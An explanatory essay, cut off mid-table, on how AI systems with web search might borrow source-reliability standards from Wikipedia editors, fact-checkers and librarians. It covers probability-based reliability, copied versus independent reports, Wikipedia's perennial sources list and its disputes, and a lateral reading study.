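# Source reliability standards for AI systems: what to borrow from Wikipedia editors, fact-checkers and librarians

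## What it means for a source to be reliable

Source reliability standards are rules for deciding which publications to believe and cite. Wikipedia editors, professional fact-checkers and librarians have each developed a set for human use. Retrieval-using AI systems now have to make the same decision. These are language models, such as chatbots with web access, that search for pages, read some of them and write an answer with citations. Their developers can invent a standard or borrow from people who have argued about sources for years. It helps to know what "reliable" means before borrowing a rule, because everyday use of the word mixes several different meanings.

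### From question to cited answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for software developers, describes how the company's AI model, Claude, searches the web. Claude first decides whether a question requires a search. It searches for a share price, for example, but usually not for basic science. It then writes a query, and Anthropic's servers run the search and return each result with its address, title, content and the date the site was last updated. The results include no rating of the publisher. Claude can search again, typically running one to three searches in total for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Newer versions also write code to filter the results before they enter the context window, the text the model can use when answering. Finally, Claude writes a reply with citations.

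Systems that write long reports usually add a planning stage. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a workflow in which the system splits the task into sub-questions, searches and reads on each one until it meets a stopping rule, and merges the partial results. Searching and reading can also be separate steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a search returns only titles, addresses and short extracts, and the model must fetch a page to read it in full.

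Judgements about sources enter at several points along this route, some before the model has read anything. The search engine's ranking determines which pages are candidates. The developer can narrow these further. Anthropic's tool, for example, accepts a list of allowed or blocked sites. When the model chooses which results to open, it may see little more than a title and an extract. Once it has read the pages, it must decide which to rely on where they disagree, whether it has enough to stop, which ones to cite and how firmly to word the answer. Early mistakes are hard to repair, because the model can't use a page it never opened to correct one it read.

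A search engine returns a ranked list and leaves the reader to choose among the sources. A language model makes that choice for the reader. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compares the two and notes that a language model turns the question into several searches and returns one written answer, so users are less likely to click through to the sources or even notice which ones were used.

### Four questions about one page

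Suppose a user asks whether a herbal syrup shortens colds, and the system finds a claim on the manufacturer's website that the syrup shortens them by two days.

Standard retrieval ranks documents by relevance, measured as how close their meaning is to the query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) observe in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this ranking takes no account of who published the documents. A sales page written around the words of the question can therefore rank highly.

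Whether a source is reliable is a separate question from whether it supports a given statement. The page supports the answer "the manufacturer reports that the syrup shortens a cold by two days", but not "the syrup prevents colds". An annotator can check this without knowing anything about colds. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns the check into a procedure, with guidelines for human annotators to decide whether an identified source backs a model's statement.

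A source's reliability is how likely it is to be right about a given subject, which is different from whether a particular claim is true. A company that sells a syrup might be biased about its benefits and still be correct, and a good medical journal might publish a trial that later turns out to be wrong.

In *From Search to Decision*, a survey of how developers train models to look for information, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish support from reliability and add sufficiency, which is whether all the evidence together is enough for the conclusion. They warn that agreement between an answer and a passage does not establish that the passage is reliable. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that fabricated and mistaken citations are becoming rarer as models improve, but that a system that cites flawlessly still needs trustworthy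 sources.

There is good evidence that, in practice, citations can have some of these properties and lack others. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums and graded 761,495 of the resulting citations. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of them, the source was of an unsuitable type for the subject in 27.1%, and its purpose clashed with the question in 5.1%, as when an answer to a factual question cites an advertisement. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, the rate expected if they were unrelated. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations and picked unsuitable ones in 8.0%. For Claude Haiku the figures were 12.3% and 30.1%, so a test that checked only whether sources supported the answers would have ranked it far ahead.

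That study uses "suitable" as a stand-in for "reliable." Its grades come from a table, checked by specialists, that rates each type of publication by subject. A personal blog, for example, counts as suitable for cooking but not for medicine. The grades therefore reflect expert opinion about kinds of source, and the study did not measure how often the cited pages were right.

Users care about whether a claim is true, but an AI system usually has no direct way to check. Source reliability matters because it helps the system judge what is true. Some institutions have reasons to require reliable sources even when they could do without them. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, for example, an editor who is certain that a claim is true still may not add it until a reliable source has published it. An AI system should adopt such a rule only if following it leaves users with more accurate beliefs.

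### Reliability as a probability

The cleanest definition of reliability compares the probability that a source asserts a claim of a given kind if the claim is true with the probability that it asserts the claim if the claim is false. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a formal treatment of how reports should change beliefs, labels these p and q. A perfect truth-teller has p = 1 and q = 0. If p equals q, the source's reports are uninformative and should not change anyone's opinion. Real sources fall between these extremes, and the ratio of p to q measures how much a report should change a reader's belief.

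Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 30% likely, which is odds of 3 to 7. A source then asserts the claim, and this source is nine times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by nine. The new odds are 27 to 7, which is a probability of 27/34, or about 79%.

The ratio does not depend on how much the source publishes. An outlet that reports 90% of the true stories in its field and 10% of the false ones has a ratio of nine, and so does a cautious outlet that reports 9% and 1%. But the claim's starting probability matters a lot. If it had been 1%, the same report would have raised it only to about 8%, and reaching 88% would have taken three independent reports of that quality. Wikipedia's rule that an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources fits this arithmetic.

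### Copies and independent sources

A second source of equal quality multiplies the odds by nine again, to 243 to 7, or about 97%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two weather services, for example, are independent if, given the actual weather, one service's report makes the other's no more likely. Good services can meet this condition and still agree most days, because both track the weather.

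A copy fails that test completely. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked through the algebra for two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. The weight of their joint testimony is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

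The first ratio is the weight of X's opinion, and the second is what Y adds. If Y blindly repeats everything X says, both chances in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that the same holds if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims.

Many republishers do more than copy a story but less than independently confirm it. For example, an editor who reprints agency stories might drop some that look wrong, and so be twice as likely to reprint a true story as a false one. A reprint from that editor would double the odds that the story is true.

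| What the reader has seen | Odds, true to false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| One source with a ratio of nine | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| The same source and a plain copy of it | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| The same source and a reprint by the selective editor | 54 to 7 | 89% |
| Two independent sources with a ratio of nine | 243 to 7 | 97% |

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that agreement between sources can carry weight even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra is sound whenever a follower repeats true and false claims at the same rate. Any exception must therefore involve followers who, like the selective editor, discriminate between true and false claims. There may be many such followers, including people who chose carefully whom to follow.

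*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quantifies how much agreeing reports are worth when they share a source. In its artificial cases, three reports descend from one source and each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones. They are worth about 1.7 if the correlation between the errors is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and exactly one if the reports are verbatim copies. Several AI models were then told to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, which moved their answers further from the correct probability in the cases where the errors were unrelated. The instruction is right for copies, but it discards evidence when the reports are not copies.

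In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article at another outlet. They treat this as a lower bound because their sample left out many of the matching articles. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, news agency stories were most common, followed by content shared between papers with the same owner. An AI assistant drafted the labels for these pairs, and two of the researchers checked only some of them.

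The researchers also tested whether models are more likely to accept a claim when it is repeated in copied reports. They made up people, wrote false claims about them, and showed each claim to a model either in one report or in three identical reports under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three. For phi4, a somewhat larger open model, the figures were 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could not raise the figure much. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could be chance, and accepted none of the false claims once told in a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story. These are not current models, and the experimenters supplied the note. On the open web, a system has to work out for itself that three articles share an origin, and comparing their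 wording is an unreliable way to do so. The researchers' text-matching tool caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by language models.

### Why an outlet's average misleads

So far the ratio of nine has applied to a source "on claims of a given kind", and dropping that qualification causes trouble. Suppose someone checks 1,000 claims from a news site and finds that 891 of the 900 about sport are right, but only 59 of the 100 about medicine. In total, 950 claims are right, so a rating service could fairly report 95% accuracy.

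The site's overall accuracy of 95% is close to useless for a medical question. If we assume for simplicity that the site errs equally often on true and false claims, being right 95% of the time gives a ratio of 95 to 5, or 19. A reader who initially gives a medical claim a 30% chance of being true would raise that to 89% using the overall figure. The site's medical record gives a ratio of 59 to 41, about 1.4, which raises it only to 38%. The 95% mostly reflects how much sport the site prints. If the site printed equal amounts of sport and medicine, and each desk stayed as accurate as it is now, the overall figure would be 79%.

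Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a source can be reliable for some claims and not others. For example, a newspaper is not a reliable source for medical claims. The policy also separates four things editors may mean by "source": the work, its author, the publication and the publisher. All four can affect reliability, but a score for a whole website captures only part of that.

Narrower records contain fewer claims, so they give less certain estimates of reliability. If 59 of 100 medical claims are correct, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 68%. Splitting the record again, into cancer and nutrition for example, may leave too few cases to conclude anything. Anyone who grades sources has to choose between a broad grade that may not apply to the question and a narrow one based on only a few checks.

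### Choosing between experts

All of this arithmetic assumes that the ratio is known. Someone who knows little about a subject has to estimate it, and philosophers have long doubted that they can. Goldman's paper considers the hard case, in which two people who claim expertise disagree and the novice has no opinion on the subject firm enough to decide between them. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have grounds to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of interests and bias, and track records.

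Experts' arguments are among the hardest evidence for a novice to use, because only an expert can check many of the premises. A novice can still observe how each side responds to the other. If one side answers every point and the other never answers any, that is some sign that the first side knows more. Goldman calls this sign delicate, since a polished debater can give the same impression without the knowledge.

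The number of people who hold a view can mislead, because many of them may have copied it from others. In Goldman's example, creationists would not deserve more belief even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, given what is known about how each group forms its opinions. A small group of reliable people who reached their views separately can outweigh a large group that took its view from a few leaders. It is also risky to assume that people in one field are independent, because they often learned from the same teachers even when none of them copied another. An institution certifies people who have mastered what its own experts consider fundamental, so credentials are also a form of agreement, and a degree is about as trustworthy as the institution that granted it.

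Evidence of a source's interests is often easier to get, and those interests can have a large effect on its conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 paper by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which found that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps least when a whole field shares a bias, because there is no unbiased expert to prefer.

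In Goldman's view, track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Goldman argues that novices can check past answers even in a subject they do not understand, because a question can be out of reach at one time and easy at another. Hardly anyone today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such forecasts right must have knowledge that others lack, and the same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others. But Goldman concedes that novices will have such records only occasionally. A juror listening to two rival witnesses, for example, cannot go and collect theirs.

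*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches a novice could take, assessing the issue directly or assessing the people testifying. Goldman chose the second because training gives experts an advantage that a novice cannot match. A language model that has absorbed a large share of the written record can sometimes take the first. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 90% of lies about invented people after three copied reports, but only 24% of lies that contradicted facts it had learned. However, it also accepted only 20% of genuine updates to those facts. For the invented people, it had only the reports to go on and accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate. A model will often be in that position when answering questions about recent events, which are the questions that lead it to search the web.

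### What the three professions built their standards for

Each of the three professions has its own way of handling the novice's problem, and each designed it for a particular job.

Much of Wikipedia's standard exists to keep editors' own opinions out of the encyclopedia. Its no original research policy bars any idea that no reliable source has published. It also bars editors from combining facts from different sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. This restriction is valuable to readers of an encyclopedia written by strangers, but a person who asks an AI system what two conflicting studies mean for her own case is asking for the kind of conclusion the policy forbids. Editors can also decline to have an article when no reliable independent sources exist, but someone who asks a question still needs a reply, even if it is only that there is too little evidence to answer.

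Professional fact-checkers need to judge websites quickly, often ones they have never seen before. Lateral reading, which means leaving a page early to find out from other sites who is behind it, suits that job because it takes little time and requires no expertise in the subject.

Librarians teach students to judge sources. The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), the American body for academic librarians, adopted its *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015) in January 2016. One of the framework's six themes is that authority is "constructed and contextual". Its stated purpose, in the passage that Ashland University reproduces for its students, is learning that extends across a student's whole academic career. A librarian succeeds if the student judges sources better next year, even after some mistakes, whereas an AI system has to get the present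 question right, usually within seconds or minutes.

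## How Wikipedia editors judge sources

English Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. Volunteers write its articles, often under pseudonyms, and any of them can rewrite or delete another's work. They need rules that strangers can apply even when they disagree about a subject, so the rules mostly concern where a statement comes from. The central rules are in Wikipedia's verifiability policy, and a longer guideline on reliable sources adds detail. If the two conflict, the policy takes precedence.

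### From a statement to an acceptable source

The April 2024 version of the policy requires an editor who adds or restores disputed material to cite a source that directly supports it, meaning that the source states the information explicitly. Other editors may delete material that lacks such a citation, and should do so immediately if it is a contentious claim about a living person. But once someone has offered a source in good faith, an editor who still wants to remove the material must identify a specific problem with it. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales argued in 2006 that editors should aggressively remove "I heard it somewhere" claims instead of tagging them as needing a citation. An encyclopedia can take this approach because a missing sentence usually does its readers little harm.

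The source has to be published, independent and known for checking facts. Anything available to the public in some form counts as published, even the inscription on a tombstone, and editors should not reject a source because it is behind a paywall or in a distant archive. An AI system that reads only free web pages can't consult such sources.

A newspaper may be independent on one subject, such as the weather, but not on another. Wikipedia's page on independent sources gives the example of a newspaper that relies on advertising, which might not be truly independent in its coverage of the local businesses that buy the space. A newspaper's coverage of its own owner raises the same doubt.

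Editors can't inspect a newsroom, so they judge its fact-checking from outside. They look for published corrections and disclosed conflicts of interest, and they ask how many people review a text before publication. They also look at whether publications they already trust cite the source for facts. This is a useful sign, but those publications may have repeated the source without checking it. Political or religious bias does not disqualify a source that checks its facts, although editors may name the source in the sentence so readers can allow for the bias.

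The policy lists four meanings of "source" and the guideline lists three, because the guideline does not separate a newspaper or journal from the company that publishes it. Whichever meaning they use, editors have to check that the source suits the claim. A publisher's website is good evidence that a book exists and of who wrote it, but poor evidence of the book's quality. Publishers have little to gain by inventing titles and could be sued over a false author credit.

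Age can count for or against a source. In medicine, editors prefer recent work because new findings overturn old ones. In history, reports from close to an event tend to have the most detail and the fewest copying errors, though later historians have had time to gather and reconcile the reports. Early news reports often contain serious mistakes, so editors should wait a day or two before adding details of a current event.

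Editors also prefer secondary sources to primary ones. They may take a specific fact from a primary source, such as a date from a court ruling, but any interpretation of the ruling has to come from someone else's published analysis. In science, they would rather cite a review of many studies than a single study.

### Material with its own rules

An opinion column is a reliable source for its author's views but rarely for anything else, so an editor who cites one should name the author. Headlines don't count as reliable sources, because they are written to attract readers and often overstate the story. A news story that repeats a press release with minimal changes is only as reliable as the press release. Ten newspapers that carry the same news agency report count as one source, the agency, though editors can easily apply this rule only when the newspapers credit the agency.

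Editors generally don't accept self-published material, including personal websites, newsletters and most social media posts, because nobody independent has reviewed it. They make an exception for established experts whose work in the field has appeared in reliable, independent publications, but never for claims about other living people. They also accept what people and organisations publish about themselves, provided the claims are neither exceptional nor unduly self-serving.

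Preprints are research papers posted online before peer review. Editors put them in the same class as blogs because anyone can post one. If a journal later publishes the paper, editors should cite the journal and may link to the preprint as a free copy. The expert exception is open to argument, and according to Wikipedia's information page on citing preprints, editors often use it to justify citing unreviewed work.

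Wikipedia's strictest sourcing rules apply to medicine. The guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* requires third-party secondary sources, ideally systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Part of its justification is that two companies failed to reproduce many published results. Scientists at Bayer reported in 2011 replicating only about 20 to 25% of the prominent studies they examined, and scientists at Amgen reported in 2012 replicating 6 of 53. These figures are low enough to make a single striking study weak evidence, but they are not an error rate for medical research in general, because neither company drew a random sample.

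Wikipedia's medical sourcing rules apply to individual statements, whatever the article is about. Wiki Education's *When do these MEDRS guidelines apply?*, a training page for people learning to edit Wikipedia, says the rules apply if someone could use the statement to draw conclusions about their own health. The claim that a herbal syrup shortens colds would need a medical source even in an article about the company that makes the syrup. Another page in the training, *poor medical sources*, tells learners to avoid nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews, even papers by top researchers.

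Editors have also tightened the rules on machine-written text. In May 2024 the guideline warned that language models invent facts and citations, but it did not rule out machine-written text that a person had properly checked. By June 2025, Wikipedia's artificial intelligence page described the relevant section as being against citing AI-generated content.

### How the perennial sources list works

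Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same outlets, so since 2018 they have recorded their conclusions in a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. An entry usually begins with a question on the public reliable sources noticeboard. If the question is important or the disagreement persists, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor may join. In March 2025, for example, editors on the noticeboard considered whether to rate the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor, which Wikipedia cited 89 times, as "generally reliable", "additional considerations" or "generally unreliable", or to deprecate it. The outcome depends on how well the arguments fit Wikipedia's policies, not on the number of votes, and normally only a newer request for comment can overturn it.

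Editors can also add a source to the list based on informal discussions. They generally expect at least two significant ones, and a noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading can qualify if two editors commented on the source's reliability. Read literally, the rule would allow the same two editors to meet this requirement by commenting in both discussions.

| Category | What editors concluded | What happens to a citation |
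|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise | It normally stands, though editors still decide how much weight to give it |
| No consensus, or marginally reliable | Editors disagreed, or trusted it only in some circumstances | Editors judge each use separately |
| Generally unreliable | Questionable in most cases | Editors should normally find a better source, and never use this one for facts about a living person |
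| Deprecated | Generally unreliable, after a formal request for comment | A software filter may warn the editor, who can dismiss the warning |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually link spam | The software blocks the edit unless editors have approved that specific link |

Editors blacklist sources in response to abuse, so sources in this last category are not necessarily less accurate than deprecated ones. Converting the five categories into a five-point accuracy score would wrongly rank every blacklisted source below every deprecated one.

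Editors disagree about what separates a "deprecated" source from an "unreliable" one. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes deprecation mainly as a way to save time by ending repetitive debates. In a March 2024 debate about the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, a US government broadcaster, one editor wanted to deprecate only outlets that try to deceive (the debate is in the noticeboard's *Archive 437*). The editor argued that readers should think a claim less likely to be true after seeing such an outlet make it. A careless source is only slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false, while a deceptive source is more likely to make it if it is false.

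The list does not approve or ban sources outright. A generally reliable newspaper can be a poor source outside its field, and editors can still cite a deprecated source for uncontroversial facts about itself. According to the list, editors should not cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, for facts, but they can cite it for its opinions. A source may be missing from the list because it is so good, so bad or so obscure that nobody needed to discuss it. An AI system would therefore be wrong to treat every unlisted site as suspect.

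Ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list can remain in use after the evidence for them is out of date. The list marks a source as stale after four calendar years without discussion, but editors generally assume that the old rating still holds. As of May 2024, editors had last discussed the preprint server arXiv in 2015 and Answers.com in 2010. On the list's talk page, editors have complained that the list is too long, that it includes outlets such as the BBC whose reliability nobody disputes, and that few people took part in some of the discussions.

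Editors also make mistakes when they judge many sources at once. In 2019 they deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine along with a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine. A year later, editors pointed out that nobody had explicitly discussed the channel. They reversed its blacklisting and rated it "generally unreliable".

### Four disputed ratings

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source editors deprecated. Wikipedia's own article on the list, *Perennial sources list*, recounts the dispute. In February 2017, supporters of the ban pointed to the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* suggested in an editorial that the editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than they cared about accuracy.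 Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated its sister paper, *The Mail on Sunday*, in 2020. The opponents had a good point about subjects and dates, and editors distinguished more between them in the next three cases.

In 2010, editors concluded that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, citing its coverage of COVID-19, allegations that it had spread misinformation about climate change, and its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. A 2022 decision made it marginally reliable on those two subjects, and by June 2024 its rating on them had fallen to generally unreliable. More than 100 editors have taken part in the debates, which run to hundreds of thousands of words, and some questions remain open. In March 2025, an editor asked whether the rating covered political reports by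 local stations that Fox owns. A respondent replied in the noticeboard's *Archive 472* that the 2022 decision had excluded affiliates and that a 2023 decision did not mention them. The respondent thought the answer would probably depend on whether a station had done its own reporting or reposted Fox's, which a program cannot determine by looking up the website's name.

Wikipedia editors rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods. They consider it generally reliable before October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures took over. They reached no consensus on the next two years, during which they think editorial standards declined. They rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, because it had begun to publish AI-generated articles full of factual errors. Editors made the downgrade in February 2023, after the practice became public, so readers had no warning from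 the list for about three months. Editors then began to question other Red Ventures sites, such as Bankrate, that had published AI-generated articles around the same time. Shared ownership was a useful clue that errors on different sites had a common cause.

Wikipedia editors rate the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, differently depending on the topic. In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, they concluded that it was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and published misinformation on the conflict without retracting it. Editors still rated it generally reliable on other topics, including extremism in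 the United States. They trusted its database of hate symbols for the existence of a symbol but not for its history.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources. Rating a source by topic comes close to the ideal of judging it claim by claim, but readers must still decide which claims belong to the conflict, and people disagree about that.

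### Whether the list changes what editors cite

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, measured how English Wikipedia's references changed between 2010 and 2020. Among sentences that a trained classifier judged to need a citation, the share without one fell by about 20 percentage points. The share of citations that pointed to deprecated or blacklisted sources stayed below 1% throughout. In a random sample of articles, that share began to fall in 2018, the year the list appeared.

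The median time before someone removed a citation to a source fell from about 146 days in the year before editors listed the source as unreliable to 45 days in the year after. Some of that drop might have happened without the list, since editors tend to list a source when they are already worried about it.

The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 condemned domains fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% in 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 domains on an independent list of false and misleading news sites stayed at 0.65%. Editors were evidently acting on their own list, not just becoming more careful about dubious sites in general.

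This is good evidence that editors follow the list, but it does not show that articles became more accurate. The researchers used the list's grades to define a risky citation and did not check whether the cited pages supported the text. They also left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* out of the main analysis because editors had repeatedly debated their status. Citations to those two papers tended to survive much longer.

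The English list influences other editions of Wikipedia unevenly. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found 5.2 million articles, in 314 language editions, that cited at least one source on the English list. Only 12 editions had their own list, and editors actively maintained only six of those. The English list had 1,156 domains, against 211 on the Chinese list, 60 on the Russian and 51 on the Swedish. Only 15% of the Russian list's domains also appeared on the English one. Even in English, just 22.9% of articles cited any listed domain, so the list offers no help with most articles.

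Sources condemned on English Wikipedia are common in other language editions. The *Daily Mail* appeared in 181 editions. Lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper on the English blacklist, appeared often in Russian and Armenian articles. Some bad citations seem to spread through translation. Of the Uzbek articles that cited a condemned source, 73% had begun as translations, compared with under 5% in large editions such as Russian and German. Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that editors of different editions could develop a list together, but doubt that they would easily agree on it. Citation counts don't show whether local editors know a source better than English-speaking editors do or share its biases.

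### The charge of political bias

American conservatives have complained about the list since at least 2019, when editors deprecated several pro-Trump outlets, including *The Epoch Times* and The Gateway Pundit. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list a blacklist of conservative outlets. The *New York Post* cited the group in an editorial and demanded that technology companies block Wikipedia until it changed. Other critics object that nobody knows who the volunteers are or how anyone vets them.

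Defenders reply that editors judge accuracy, not opinion. According to Wikipedia's article on the list, editors rate *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, which both have conservative editorial pages, as generally reliable. They rate the left-wing *Daily Kos* as generally unreliable and have deprecated The Grayzone, MintPress News and Occupy Democrats. The debates are public and archived, so a critic can read the reasons for a rating and challenge them. In *Slate* in 2025, the journalist Stephen Harrison defended the decisions as carefully considered, but conceded that editors could do more to explain why they treat advocacy groups as reliable in some contexts but not others.

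Examples from both sides of politics can't show whether editors grade outlets fairly. Researchers cited by Baigutanova and colleagues found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news sources that English Wikipedia uses. Biased editors would produce such a lean, but so would fair editors if conservative outlets made more factual errors. To distinguish bias from accurate grading, someone would have to check a sample of claims from each outlet without knowing which outlet made them, then see whether outlets with equal error rates received equal grades. The public archive lets readers inspect the editors' reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the grades match the error rates.

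The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that Wikipedia came to take sides after its editors fought over how to apply its initially ambiguous rules to fringe ideas. Those who wanted firmer treatment of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories won. Many on the losing side, which Steinsson describes as more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism, became discontented and left. The remaining editors could agree more easily on still firmer rules, and source ratings became one of their tools. Steinsson thinks this improved Wikipedia's content but also gave it a reputation for a liberal slant in American politics.

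If Steinsson is right, a consensus among today's editors is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because some of the people who would have disagreed no longer edit Wikipedia. Their absence matters little on the question of whether vaccines cause autism, where they were wrong, but on a disputed political story a dissenting editor might have caught a mistake that everyone else was inclined to overlook.

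The argument has since shifted to the editors' anonymity. *Slate* reported in February 2025 that the creators of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government led by the Heritage Foundation, wanted to expose the identities of Wikipedia editors. By March 2026, editors had deprecated and blacklisted the foundation. In February 2026 they also blacklisted archive.today, a service that stores copies of web pages and has no obvious connection to this dispute, and began removing about 695,000 links to it.

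### Rules about truth and rules about encyclopedias

A developer who borrows from Wikipedia's editors has to separate the rules that make a statement more likely to be true from the rules that let strangers write an encyclopedia together, which the editors themselves never had to do.

The first group includes the rules on copies and interests, as well as those on matching a source to the claim, distrusting headlines, preferring newer evidence where knowledge changes quickly, and demanding more evidence for exceptional claims. Each helps a reader estimate how much a report should change their mind. The preference for medical reviews mostly belongs here too, since one study is weak evidence for anyone. But a rare disease may have no review, and if only two trials exist, a system that refused to look at them would leave a person with the disease worse informed.

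The requirement that a reliable source must already have published a statement belongs to the second group. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* explains that the rule appeals to editors because they can leave the question of what is true to third parties instead of fighting over it. The essay also concedes that those third parties may be wrong. An AI system doesn't have to settle disputes between editors, and it can tell a user that the published sources look mistaken and why.

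Wikipedia bans editors from interpreting primary sources because readers can't tell whether an anonymous editor is competent to do so. But someone who asks an AI system whether a lease allows pets wants it to read the lease. For a company's revenue, the company's official accounts are usually better than a newspaper's summary of them. Seo and colleagues found that answers often distorted their sources, so the model's reading still needs to be checked against the document. Wikipedia's rule doesn't require that check, though a secondary source can help with it.

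Waiting also does an encyclopedia little harm, because its articles last for decades. Editors can leave out a breaking story for two days, or a preprint until a journal accepts it. A user who asks an AI system about that morning's earthquake needs the early reports, along with a warning that the details may change. The case against a general ban on preprints is even stronger, because in a fast-moving field a preprint may be the only full account of a result, and Wikipedia's own rule lets editors cite the same findings once a journal has published them. Peer review is evidence that someone competent has looked for errors, so a system should give less weight to a paper that lacks it, and then consider who wrote the paper, what data it contains and whether anyone else has reproduced the result.

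## How fact-checkers judge sources

A fact-checker on a deadline may have two minutes to judge a website that nobody has rated, whereas Wikipedia editors discussed the Anti-Defamation League for two months before rating it. Some fact-checkers verify a publication's own articles before they appear, and others publish verdicts on claims already in circulation. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, cite ethnographic research that divides the job into five steps: choosing a claim, contacting the person who made it, tracing the claim, consulting experts and showing the work. Fact-checkers repeatedly come across pages from publishers they have never heard of as they do this.

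### Three groups on live websites

The best-known evidence on how they handle such pages comes from a small study, Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017). The researchers watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. They chose historians because historians evaluate documents for a living. Participants could go anywhere on the web and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. The paper reports three of the six tasks in detail.

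In the first task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional organisation of paediatricians in the world, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site the more reliable. Five historians wouldn't commit themselves. Fifteen of the 25 students chose the College, five chose the Academy, and only three worked out how the two organisations differed.

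The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site's "About" page says it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Neither website mentions that both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants who had not reached the institute after five minutes received a hint and up to three more minutes.

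In the third task, participants read a news story about nine school students who had won a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California, then had five minutes to find out who paid the legal bill. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
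| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
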